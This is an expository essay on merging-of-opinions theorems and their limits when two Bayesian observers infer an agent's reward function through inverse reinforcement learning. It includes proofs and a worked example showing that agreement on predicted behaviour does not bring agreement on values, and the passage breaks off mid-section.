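# Merging of opinions and the missing convergence theorem for inferred values

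## What would it mean for observers to converge on an agent's values?

In probability theory, merging of opinions means that people who start with different probabilities come to make nearly the same predictions once they have seen enough of the same evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the best-known theorem about it in 1962. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a newer field, which *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. The reward function formally represents what the agent values, and the policy is how it chooses actions.

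If two observers start with different guesses about what an agent wants and watch it forever, must they end up agreeing about what it wants? The observers could be people trying to understand another person, a machine that learns what people want from what they do, or people trying to work out a machine's goals.

### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a probability and revises them all by a fixed rule. Suppose a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. Ann thinks both rates are equally probable, while Bob gives 60% only a one in ten chance of being the true rate. These starting probabilities are their priors.

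Now the coin lands heads. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability it gives to what happened, here 0.4 or 0.6. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(E \mid H')\,P(H')}$$

Ann's probability for the 60% coin rises from 50% to 60%, and Bob's from 10% to about 14%. These new probabilities are their posteriors, and the step from prior to posterior is called conditioning.

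Many flips are easier to follow in odds. Each head multiplies the odds on the 60% coin by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. These factors don't depend on the priors, so they are the same for Ann and Bob. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5^20, or roughly 3,300, so Ann now gives the 60% coin a probability of 99.97% and Bob gives it 99.7%. Ann's odds are still nine times Bob's, and will be after any number of flips. But they now make almost the same prediction for the next flip, with Ann giving heads a 59.99% chance and Bob 59.95%.

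(Conditioning also leaves some things alone. If the evidence is equally probable under two hypotheses, the ratio between their probabilities stays where the prior put it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this preservation of ratios as the essence of the rule.)

The shrinking influence of the prior matters to Bayesians because many of them hold that any coherent prior is permissible. Critics worry that this view permits too much. One reply is that people may start with whatever coherent priors they like, provided that shared evidence then brings their opinions together. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces the idea back at least to Bruno de Finetti in 1937 and attributes its later popularity to the "element of objectivity" it lends to subjective probabilities. *Change My View?* (2026) adopts the philosophers Nielsen and Stewart's term "optimistic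 thesis" for the general hope that rational agents who acquire the same evidence will resolve their disagreements.

### How values produce behaviour

To ask whether the thesis holds for values, one needs a model in which values produce evidence. The usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes an environment for an agent to act in. It has four parts:

- a set $S$ of states the environment can be in;
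- a set $A$ of actions;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes a reward count for $\gamma$ times as much with every step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and that the earlier history makes no further difference.

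A reward function $R(s, a, s')$ then gives a number to each step the agent can take. (Some authors use simpler versions. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward depend on the state alone.) A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on, and the value of an action, its Q-value, is what the agent can expect if it takes that action first:

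$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, \pi\Big]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible ever after.

In a minimal example, someone stands at the same street corner every evening and goes either to a vegetarian café or to a doughnut shop. The café is worth 1 to her, the doughnut shop is worth 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Going to the café every evening is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. So $Q^*$ is 10 for the café and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the doughnut shop, which means that choosing the doughnut shop for one evening lowers the value by 1.

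None of this yet says what she will do. For that an observer needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward function produces a policy. Under exact optimality the agent takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$, so she goes to the café every evening, and one doughnut is enough to refute the hypothesis that she has this reward function. (If two actions tie for best, the observer also has to assume something about how she picks between them.) Boltzmann choice is more forgiving:

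$$\pi_R(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random. At $\beta = 1$ she goes to the café 73% of the time, at $\beta = 5$ more than 99% of the time, and as $\beta$ grows without limit Boltzmann choice turns into exact optimality. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which seems roughly right for people. There is an oddity in the formula, though: she weighs tonight's options as if she would never slip again, when $\beta$ implies that she will. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, avoid this by having the agent's expected utility allow for her own noisy choices later on. (The café and the doughnut shop are theirs too, in a more elaborate neighbourhood.)

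Ramachandran and Amir used a Boltzmann-type likelihood in their Bayesian version of IRL, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls Boltzmann rationality the standard model. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which this model helped to predict people's behavior or to learn from their demonstrations. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) mention as alternatives a model in which the agent is rational apart from occasional lapses and one in which the probability of a whole trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward. Within the Bayesian framework, each of these models supplies a different likelihood.

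### Two observers, one endless record

Ann and Bob now watch an agent instead of a coin. Both know the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Both use the same behavioural model, with the same $\beta$. The agent has one true reward function, $R^*$, and keeps to one policy. Ann and Bob differ only in their priors over reward functions, $p_A$ and $p_B$. By time $t$ they have both seen the record $h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t)$, and the record never ends. Ann's posterior is

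$$p_A(R \mid h_t) \propto p_A(R) \prod_{k<t} \pi_R(a_k \mid s_k)$$

and Bob's is the same with his prior in place of hers. The transition probabilities belong in the likelihood too, but they are the same for every reward function and so, as Bajgar and colleagues point out, they cancel.

Suppose only two reward functions are possible at the street corner, one that gives the café 1 and the doughnut shop 0, and another that does the reverse. With $\beta = 1$, each café visit multiplies the odds that the agent prefers the café by 0.731/0.269, or about 2.7. If Bob initially gives this a probability of 10%, his probability will be above 99.9% once café visits outnumber doughnut visits by ten. Observers converge here as fully as they did in the coin example.

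Real problems have far more than two candidate reward functions, and reasonable people can hold very different priors over them. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who claims no knowledge, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero for one who expects most states to carry negligible reward. For an observer who thinks the agent is pursuing a few definite goals, they suggest a Beta distribution with one peak at low rewards and another at high ones.

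An observer also can't avoid choosing a prior by using a method that never mentions one. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) presents such a method. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when the agent's policy is optimal and fully specified, this method returns the single most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. Ideally, the choice of prior would matter less as the record grows, the way Bob's one in ten did with the coin.

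The endless record is an idealisation that ensures any remaining disagreement can't be due to a shortage of data. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on whether a machine could learn a utility function that captures what humans care about, idealises further. It assumes unlimited data and computing power, including the ability to put a person into any simulated environment, with false memories, and see what she does. Ann and Bob, by contrast, watch one agent in one environment and cannot intervene.

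### Three meanings of "convergence"

*Merging* is about predictions. To predict, Ann averages over the reward functions she still takes seriously, weighting each by its posterior probability:

$$P_A(E \mid h_t) = \int P(E \mid h_t, R)\, dp_A(R \mid h_t)$$

Here $E$ is any event in the agent's future, for example "she goes to the café on more than half of all remaining evenings". Ann and Bob merge if the largest gap between their probabilities, taken over all such events, goes to zero:

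$$\sup_E \big|P_A(E \mid h_t) - P_B(E \mid h_t)\big| \to 0$$

This gap is the total variation distance between their predictions. It is a strict measure because it includes events that take infinitely many evenings to settle. (Vovk studies forecasts one step ahead, and contrasts them with the infinite horizon of Blackwell and Dubins.) But $E$ is always an event in behaviour, and rewards are used only to calculate its probability.

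*Posterior consistency* means convergence to the truth. Ann's posterior is consistent if the probability she gives to every neighbourhood of $R^*$, however small, goes to 1. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, gives a theorem to this effect for evidence that arrives in independent draws, provided that no two values of the unknown parameter produce the same distribution of evidence.

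*Agreement about rewards* holds if the distance between the two observers' posteriors, $p_A(\cdot \mid h_t)$ and $p_B(\cdot \mid h_t)$, goes to zero, regardless of which rewards those posteriors come to favor.

The difference between these meanings hardly matters for a coin, which is probably why people conflate them. A coin's bias is its tendency to land heads, so anyone who can predict the flips perfectly knows the bias. But a reward function is a claim about why an agent acts as it does, and more than one reward function can correctly predict the same behavior.

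Some of the implications do go through. If Ann and Bob both close in on $R^*$, they necessarily close in on each other. And if their posteriors over rewards come together in total variation distance, their predictions have to come together as well. Each reward function makes the same predictions whether Ann or Bob is using it, because they share a behavioural model, so their predictions can differ by no more than the weights do:

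$$\big|P_A(E \mid h_t) - P_B(E \mid h_t)\big| \le d_{TV}\big(p_A(\cdot \mid h_t),\, p_B(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)$$

An observer who sees only behaviour would need the reverse implication, that merging leads to agreement about rewards. This fails in general because different reward functions can produce the same policy.

Agreement about an agent's rewards doesn't guarantee that the observers are right. If Ann and Bob both start out certain that the woman at the corner cares only for doughnuts, and both model her choices with a Boltzmann rule, they will always agree, however often she goes to the café, because they will attribute those visits to noise.

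In that case, at least, the bad predictions should make them suspicious. Evans and colleagues describe a case without that warning, in which a man smokes every day, wishes he could quit, and regrets each cigarette. They point out that a model could predict his behaviour well and still miss what he values. If Ann and Bob both watch him and use Boltzmann choice as their behavioural model, they will agree that he values smoking, and they will correctly predict that he will smoke tomorrow.

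## What do the merging-of-opinions theorems guarantee?

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a theory in which probabilities describe how a person is prepared to bet. He also claimed that people with different probabilities come to agree when they share evidence. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, count his result among the classic theorems on merging. They also quote a 1963 article in which Savage, Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman describe merging as "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". Blackwell and Dubins gave the claim its best-known form. Their conclusion about predictions is very strong, but it depends on a premise that is more restrictive than it looks.

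### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Suppose Ann and Bob watch any endless stream of observations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, such as coin tosses or an agent's actions. Ann assigns probabilities $Q$ and Bob assigns probabilities $P$ to every event in the infinite stream, so $Q$ and $P$ determine what each of them will predict after any possible record. Let $d_n$ be the total variation distance between their predictions after $n$ observations.

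The main premise is absolute continuity. $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ ($Q \ll P$) if every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. In other words, Bob gives positive probability to every event that Ann thinks possible. Their probabilities can otherwise differ by any amount. As Nielsen and Stewart point out, the premise can hold when one of them gives an event 99% and the other gives it 1%, but it can fail when one gives an event a probability of one in a million and the other gives it exactly zero.

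**Theorem (Blackwell and Dubins, 1962).** If $Q \ll P$, then $d_n \to 0$ with $Q$-probability 1.

"With $Q$-probability 1", or "$Q$-almost surely", means that Ann gives probability 1 to merging with Bob. If $P \ll Q$ also holds, Bob gives it probability 1 too. The result also requires that both probabilities be countably additive and that the observations come from a space where conditional probabilities exist, as they do for any finite set of outcomes. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem instead assumes a common prior and different evidence.

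### Why it is true

The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, follows the likelihood ratio

$$Z_n = \frac{Q(x_1, \ldots, x_n)}{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n)}$$

which measures how much more probable the record was for Ann than for Bob. Because $Q \ll P$, there is also a likelihood ratio $Z$ for the entire infinite stream, the Radon–Nikodym derivative of $Q$ with respect to $P$. It converts Bob's probabilities into Ann's: for every event $A$, $Q(A) = \mathbb{E}_P[Z\,\mathbf{1}_A]$, where $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 if $A$ happens and 0 if it doesn't. And $Z_n$ is what Bob expects $Z$ to be, given the first $n$ observations.

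This makes $Z_n$ a martingale under $P$, meaning that Bob's expectation of its next value is always its present value. If Ann gives heads a 60% chance on the next toss and Bob gives it 50%, a head multiplies $Z_n$ by 1.2 and a tail multiplies it by 0.8. Bob thinks these are equally likely, so he expects no change on average. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never goes below zero converges with probability 1. The limit here is $Z$ by Lévy's upward theorem, so $Z_n \to Z$ with $P$-probability 1.

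*Step 1: a formula for the distance.* Once Ann and Bob have seen the record, the ratio of her probabilities to his for the rest of the stream is $Z/Z_n$. They disagree most about the event consisting of all the futures where this ratio is above 1. Ann's excess on those futures exactly balances her shortfall on the others, because her probabilities and Bob's both sum to 1. The largest gap is therefore half of Bob's average for $|Z/Z_n - 1|$:

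$$d_n = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\,|Z - Z_n| \;\big|\; x_1, \ldots, x_n\big]}{2 Z_n}$$

*Step 2: the denominator stays away from zero.* $Z_n$ tends to $Z$ with $P$-probability 1, and so with $Q$-probability 1, since Ann gives probability zero to every event that Bob gives probability zero. $Z$ may be zero on some streams, but Ann gives those streams probability $Q(Z = 0) = \mathbb{E}_P[Z\,\mathbf{1}_{\{Z=0\}}] = 0$. So with $Q$-probability 1 the denominator tends to a positive number.

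*Step 3: the numerator vanishes.* It is tempting to say that this is obvious because $Z_n \to Z$. But the numerator is an average over all the futures still open after $n$ observations, and a few futures with an enormous $Z$ could keep that average up. The remedy is to cut $Z$ at some large number $M$. Let $U = \min(Z, M)$, let $V = Z - U$ be the excess over $M$, and let $U_n$ and $V_n$ be Bob's expectations of them given the record. Then

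$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[|Z - Z_n| \,\big|\, x_1, \ldots, x_n\big] \le \mathbb{E}_P\big[|U - U_n| \,\big|\, x_1, \ldots, x_n\big] + 2V_n$$

To bound the term in $U$, let $W_m = \sup_{k \ge m} |U - U_k|$. For $n \ge m$, the term is at most Bob's expectation of $W_m$ given the record, which tends to $W_m$ as $n$ grows. $W_m$ is bounded and tends to zero as $m$ grows, because $U_k \to U$, so the term in $U$ tends to zero. Since $V_n$ tends to $V$, the numerator is at most $2V$ in the limit, which is twice the amount by which $Z$ exceeds $M$. This holds for every $M$, and $Z$ is finite, so the numerator tends to zero. Together with Step 2, this gives $d_n \to 0$ with $Q$-probability 1.

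Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”*, find the usual proof elegant but unintuitive, and give another that uses bets. Suppose Bob is sure that a coin is fair, and Ann is sure that it lands heads 60% of the time. Before every toss they agree that Bob will pay Ann \$9 if it lands heads and Ann will pay Bob \$11 if it lands tails. Bob expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = \$1 per toss, and Ann expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = \$1. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of winning an average of \$1 per toss in the long run. Ann therefore assigns probability 1 to the event that she wins this average, while Bob assigns it probability 0, so absolute continuity fails.

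The general proof works the same way. Suppose Ann thinks there is some chance that she and Bob will keep disagreeing by more than $\varepsilon$ forever. Each time they do, they can bet on an event that finitely many further observations will settle, and wait for the result before betting again. The stakes never exceed $2/\varepsilon$ and the bets are uncorrelated, so a law of large numbers still applies. Ann therefore gives positive probability to an event that Bob gives probability zero, which contradicts $Q \ll P$.

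### Two priors for one coin

QuantEcon illustrates the theorem with a skeptic and an optimist who watch the same coin. Each has a Beta($a$, $b$) prior over the coin's chance of heads $p$, with density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the prior updates to Beta($a+k$, $b+n-k$). The observer's probability of heads on the next toss is then $(a+k)/(a+b+n)$, as if the observer had seen $a$ heads and $b$ tails before the first toss. The skeptic starts with Beta(1, 8) and gives heads an 11% chance, while the optimist starts with Beta(8, 1) and gives it 89%.

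In this example, $d_n$ equals the total variation distance between their posteriors over the bias. The long-run frequency of heads reveals the bias, so any disagreement about the bias is also a disagreement about an event in the stream.

On a simulated stream from a coin with bias 0.65, the distance starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.23 after 600 tosses. The optimist's and skeptic's forecasts for the next toss get close much sooner. After $n$ tosses they differ by $7/(n+9)$, which is about one percentage point at toss 600. The remaining 0.23 comes from disagreement about the long run. The optimist gives about a 62% chance that the frequency of heads will end up above roughly 64%, and the skeptic gives about 38%.

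The likelihood ratio settles near $((1-p)/p)^7$, or about 1/76 for this coin, so even in the long run the optimist's prior gives the actual record about 76 times the probability that the skeptic's prior gives it. This doesn't prevent merging, because Step 2 only requires $Z_n$ to approach a positive number, which needn't be 1.

QuantEcon also simulates 80 streams of 2,000 tosses, each with a bias drawn from the skeptic's prior. The mean distance is 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000, when 68% of the streams have a distance below 0.30. The streams that merge most slowly come from coins with a bias under 0.004. The optimist's prior puts hardly any weight on biases that low, so it takes a great many tails to shift the optimist's beliefs toward them.

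The theorem doesn't give a rate of merging. For the coin with bias 0.65, a separate calculation shows that the distance is approximately $5.85/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 340,000 tosses to reach 0.01. Merging can be arbitrarily slow in other cases. Suppose Ann and Bob both know that a coin will be fair for a million tosses, after which it will either stay fair or land heads every time. Ann assigns probability 90% to it landing heads every time, and Bob assigns 10%. Their probabilities are mutually absolutely continuous, so they will merge, but the distance stays at 0.8 throughout the first million tosses.

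The distance also doesn't have to fall steadily. In a QuantEcon example with five possible outcomes, the distance starts at 0.20. After one observation, its expected value is 0.23 under one observer's probabilities and 0.30 under the other's, and after a second observation it is zero. Two people's probabilities for a single event can also move apart suddenly, as in an example that Nielsen and Stewart borrow from earlier work. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 10% chance of rain tomorrow, and Bob thinks there is a 90% chance. Both are about to see the toss of a fair coin that has nothing to do with the weather, and both give a 50% chance to "heads and rain, or tails and no rain". When the coin lands heads, Ann's probability for this event becomes 10% and Bob's becomes 90%, though neither has made a mistake.

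### When the truth is one fixed value

QuantEcon cautions that the theorem does not apply to the coin with bias 0.65. The skeptic and the optimist both have priors that spread smoothly between 0 and 1, so both give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. A result that holds with $Q$-probability 1 can fail on events with $Q$-probability zero. The theorem does cover the 80 streams, because QuantEcon drew their biases from the skeptic's prior.

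For one fixed bias $p$, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that, after many tosses, each posterior is close in total variation to the same normal distribution, centred on the observed frequency of heads with variance $p(1-p)/n$. The skeptic's and the optimist's posteriors are therefore close to each other. Narrowing around 0.65 would not be enough to guarantee this, because two narrow spikes side by side can be almost 1 apart in total variation. The posteriors merge because the gap between their centres shrinks like $1/n$, while their width shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

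The skeptic and the optimist merge with each other, but neither merges with the truth. Someone who knew the bias would be certain that the long-run frequency will be 0.65, while the skeptic and the optimist will always give this probability zero. Their distance from the true probabilities is therefore 1 after any number of tosses, even though their forecasts for the next toss become arbitrarily accurate. To merge with the truth about the whole future of this coin, an observer must give the true bias itself a positive probability, as someone with a finite list of candidate biases can.

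The theorem on posterior consistency in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* is Doob's, from 1949. It guarantees that the posterior concentrates on the true value, except possibly when that value belongs to a certain set with prior probability zero.

How much this exception matters depends on the prior. An observer who is certain that the coin's bias is 0.3 satisfies Doob's theorem, but her exceptional set contains every other bias. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that the exceptions can matter even with a reasonably open-minded prior when the unknown is infinite-dimensional. In their example, a statistician has to locate the centre of a distribution from noisy measurements without knowing the shape of the noise. As QuantEcon summarises the result, the posterior can be inconsistent even at parameter values in the support of the prior, which are values whose every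 neighbourhood has positive prior probability.

Philosophers have made a similar complaint about "almost surely" in general. Clark Glymour, whom Nielsen and Stewart quote, objected that the convergence theorem shows only that Bayesians are certain that a Bayesian will reach the truth, not that he will. John Earman wrote that the phrase "sometimes serves as a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept".

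### When one observer rules out what the other expects

If Ann is certain that a coin's bias is 0.75 and Bob is certain that it is 0.30, no amount of data will change either opinion. Their forecasts for the next toss always differ by 0.45, and their distance over the whole future is always 1. Their probabilities are mutually singular, which means that one of them gives probability 1 to some event to which the other gives probability 0. Mutual singularity keeps the distance at 1 as long as both agree on which finite records are possible, because conditioning on a possible record can't change a probability of 0 or 1.

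Some cases fall in between. Say Ann's prior is uniform on biases from 0 to ½, and Bob's is uniform from 0 to 1. Bob rules out nothing that Ann thinks possible, so $Q \ll P$ and Ann is certain that their opinions will merge. But Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that the bias is above ½. If it is, he will eventually be almost certain of that while Ann still gives it probability zero, and the distance will go to 1. Bob therefore gives merging a probability of 50%.

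Nielsen and Stewart prove that this pattern is general. Any $P$ can be split into two parts,

$$P = \delta P^a + (1 - \delta) P^s$$

where $P^a$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, and $P^s$ and $Q$ are mutually singular. Suppose that Ann can condition on any finite record that Bob thinks possible, and that the stream eventually settles every event under discussion. Then Bob gives probability $\delta$ to merging with Ann, and probability $1 - \delta$ to their distance tending to 1. They call this the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. One can picture a coin with bias $\delta$ that decides whether Bob's probabilities are really $P^a$, in which case Blackwell–Dubins applies, or $P^s$, in which case nothing can reconcile him with Ann. Bob must give probability zero to anything else, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or going up and down forever.

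The law implies a converse of Blackwell–Dubins. Under the same conditions, Bob can give probability 1 to merging only if $P \ll Q$. (Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved this in 1994 for a narrower class of evidence.) So even a better proof could not drop the assumption of absolute continuity under these conditions.

Observers can also fail to merge without holding such blunt views. Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 that if two observers both treat the observations as independent, and agree at each step on what is possible, then their probabilities are either mutually absolutely continuous or mutually singular. Suppose Bob expects every measurement to come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Ann agrees, except that she expects the $m$-th measurement to have mean $\mu_m$. They merge if the squares of the $\mu_m$ have a finite sum, as they do for $\mu_m = 2/m$. For $\mu_m =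 2/\sqrt{m}$ the sum is infinite, and the distance stays at 1. Even then, their forecasts for the next measurement, or for the next thousand, converge. Kalai and Lehrer call this weak merging, and it would be enough for most practical purposes.

Absolute continuity is a weak requirement when there are finitely many possibilities, since an observer only has to give each one some probability. Miller and Sanchirico argue that this makes people underestimate how strong the requirement is when the possibilities are infinite streams. For example, someone who treats every sequence of coin tosses as equally probable is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be exactly ½, even though treating them this way seems as open-minded as possible. More generally, if Bob is sure that some statistic of the stream will converge to a certain value, absolute continuity requires Ann to be sure of the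 same value, whatever the statistic.

Miller and Sanchirico also suggest thinking of a prior as a table with one forecast for every possible finite record. If Ann and Bob filled in their tables at random, nobody would expect the entries for long records to start matching. Absolute continuity makes them match, so it must already require a great deal of agreement between the priors. Restricting both observers to the same countable list of possible streams would make the premise easy to satisfy, but Miller and Sanchirico object that this still assumes agreement, because the observers would first have to agree on the list.

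Nielsen and Stewart conclude that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity. They ask whose probabilities a rational person's should be absolutely continuous with respect to. In large spaces, no single distribution could serve as the standard for all the others. One could object that scientists in the same field do share enough assumptions. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this is an empirical claim that needs evidence, and that one can't defend it by defining a scientific community as people who give probability zero to the same things. This seems right to me about people in general, but it has much less force for observers who already share a statistical model.

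### Savage's axioms are not enough

Blackwell and Dubins also assume that probabilities are countably additive, which means that for an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Savage's axioms guarantee this only for finitely many events. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that the difference matters.

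In their counterexample, Ann is certain that a stream of zeros and ones will contain infinitely many ones. Bob gives half his probability to Ann's view and half to the view that the ones will eventually stop for good, but he gives probability zero to each stopping point. (Countable additivity would forbid this, because the probabilities of the stopping points would have to add up to a half.) Because half his probability goes to Ann's view, Bob rules out nothing that she thinks possible. As they watch the stream, the ones keep coming. Any finite record refutes only finitely many stopping points, and Bob already gave those probability zero. So he never becomes less inclined to think that the ones will stop, and the gap between him and Ann stays at ½.

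Pomatto and colleagues also identify exactly which opinions merge with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to them, using a slightly weaker notion of merging in which the distance goes to zero in probability. An opinion has this property if and only if it isn't a mixture of two different opinions that give the same probability to every finite record. The data can never favour one part of such a mixture over the other. Every countably additive opinion has the property, and so do some that are only finitely additive. But Savage's axioms alone don't guarantee the agreement he claimed.

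### What this gives observers of an agent

Ann and Bob from the previous section are in a better position than two arbitrary Bayesians because they share a behavioural model. Their predictions therefore average the same probabilities and differ only in the weights, which come from their priors $p_A$ and $p_B$.

If $p_A$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $p_B$, then $Q \ll P$. Suppose Bob gives probability zero to some event in the agent's behaviour. Then the event has probability zero under every reward function, except perhaps those in a set to which $p_B$ gives probability zero. The prior $p_A$ also gives that set probability zero, so Ann's probability for the event, averaged over reward functions, is zero too.

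This replaces a condition on infinite streams with a much milder condition on priors over rewards. Gaussian and Laplacian priors, for instance, have positive density everywhere, so they are mutually absolutely continuous. If one observer holds each prior, both can be certain that their predictions about the agent's entire future behavior will converge. A uniform prior over a bounded range of rewards is absolutely continuous with respect to a Gaussian prior but not vice versa, so the theorem's guarantee applies only to the observer with the uniform prior.

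As with the coin of bias 0.65, a smooth prior gives any single reward function probability zero, including the true one, $R^*$. If Ann's prior gives $R^*$ positive probability, then merging with $Q$-probability 1 implies merging when $R^*$ is the truth. If her prior gives $R^*$ probability zero, the observers need a further argument to show that they will merge, as the skeptic and the optimist did.

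The theorem's guarantee covers only events that the stream eventually settles. Nielsen and Stewart state this premise explicitly and call it complete evidence. The proof uses it to show that $Z_n$ converges to $Z$ itself and not merely to Bob's best estimate of $Z$ from the whole stream. An agent's reward function meets this condition only if the agent's behaviour eventually reveals what that function is.

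## Why does agreement about behaviour not become agreement about values?

A woman leaves home every morning, walks either left or right, and then comes back. Ann and Bob watch her, and they already agree about nearly everything. Both know that her discount factor is 0.9 and that the walk out and the walk back each take one step. Both model her choices with the Boltzmann rule at $\beta = \ln 4$, which makes her four times as likely to take an option as an alternative worth 1 less. They are unsure only about which of three reward functions she has:

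- $R_1$: walking left pays 1, and every other step pays 0.
- $R_2$: walking left pays −0.8, the walk back from the left pays 2, and every other step pays 0.
- $R_3$: walking right pays 0.611, and every other step pays 0.

$R_1$ might describe someone who enjoys the park on the left, and $R_2$ someone who dreads the gym there but feels wonderful on the way home.

Whichever way she goes, she ends up at home with the same prospects, so only the rewards along the trip affect her choice. Under $R_1$, left is worth 1 more than right. Under $R_2$ it is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 2, which is also 1 more. Under $R_3$ it is worth 0.611 less. She therefore goes left with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 under both $R_1$ and $R_2$, and with probability 1/(1 + 4^0.611), or about 0.3, under $R_3$. ($R_2$ is $R_1$ after potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing behaviour.)

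Ann's prior over the three is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and Bob's is (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). In the first ten mornings, the woman goes left eight times. This record has probability 0.8^8 × 0.2^2 under both $R_1$ and $R_2$, and 0.3^8 × 0.7^2 under $R_3$, which is about 209 times smaller. The limits in the table are for a woman who goes left on 80% of mornings forever.

| | Ann, start | Ann, day 10 | Ann, limit | Bob, start | Bob, day 10 | Bob, limit |
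|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 0.600 | 0.749 | 0.75 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.20 |
| $R_2$ | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.796 | 0.80 |
| $R_3$ | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Left tomorrow | 0.700 | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.550 | 0.798 | 0.80 |

The gap between their forecasts for the next morning falls from 0.15 to about 0.002. The distance between their forecasts for her whole future, which is the quantity in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, falls from 0.30 to about 0.004. But the total variation distance between their posteriors over reward functions rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and stays there.

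Ann and Bob have both become more confident in $R_1$ because the record all but eliminated $R_3$, and each of them divided its probability between $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the proportions they already held, 3 to 1 for Ann and 1 to 4 for Bob. This removed some of their agreement, since both had given $R_3$ a probability of at least 20%.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the woman likes walking left, not about how to label the same opinion. In the limit, Ann's average for the woman's reward from walking left is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.55, and Bob's is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.44. So Ann expects that the woman likes the walk, and Bob expects that she puts up with it. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a 2011 result by Choi and Kim that the posterior mean can be a reward function whose optimal policy conflicts with what the agent did, because the mean also includes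 reward functions that fit the behaviour badly. That problem doesn't arise here, because once $R_3$ is ruled out, Ann's and Bob's average reward functions both imply that the woman goes left exactly 80% of the time.

### The general result

To see what happens with other agents and other priors, it helps to treat the reward function and the behaviour as one joint uncertainty. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, describe a Bayesian model as a single probability measure on the product of "parameters × observations". Here the parameter is the reward function $R$ and the observation is the endless record $\omega$. Let $P_R$ be the probabilities that the shared behavioural model gives to records when the reward function is $R$. Then Ann's probability that the reward function lies in some set $B$ and the record in some set $E$ is

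$$\mathbb{P}_A(R \in B,\ \omega \in E) = \int_B P_R(E)\, dp_A(R)$$

and Bob's is the same with $p_B$ in place of $p_A$. Two reward functions are equivalent if $P_R = P_{R'}$, that is, if they give the same probability to every event in behaviour. Write $[R]$ for the equivalence class of $R$. In the example the classes are $\{R_1, R_2\}$ and $\{R_3\}$.

*Predictions merge.* If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are mutually absolutely continuous, so are their probabilities for behaviour. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, both observers are then certain that their predictions will merge. The argument that extends absolute continuity from rewards to behaviour also extends it to events about pairs.

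*Odds within a class never move.* If $R$ and $R'$ are equivalent, they give every finite record the same probability, and Bayes' rule leaves their odds alone:

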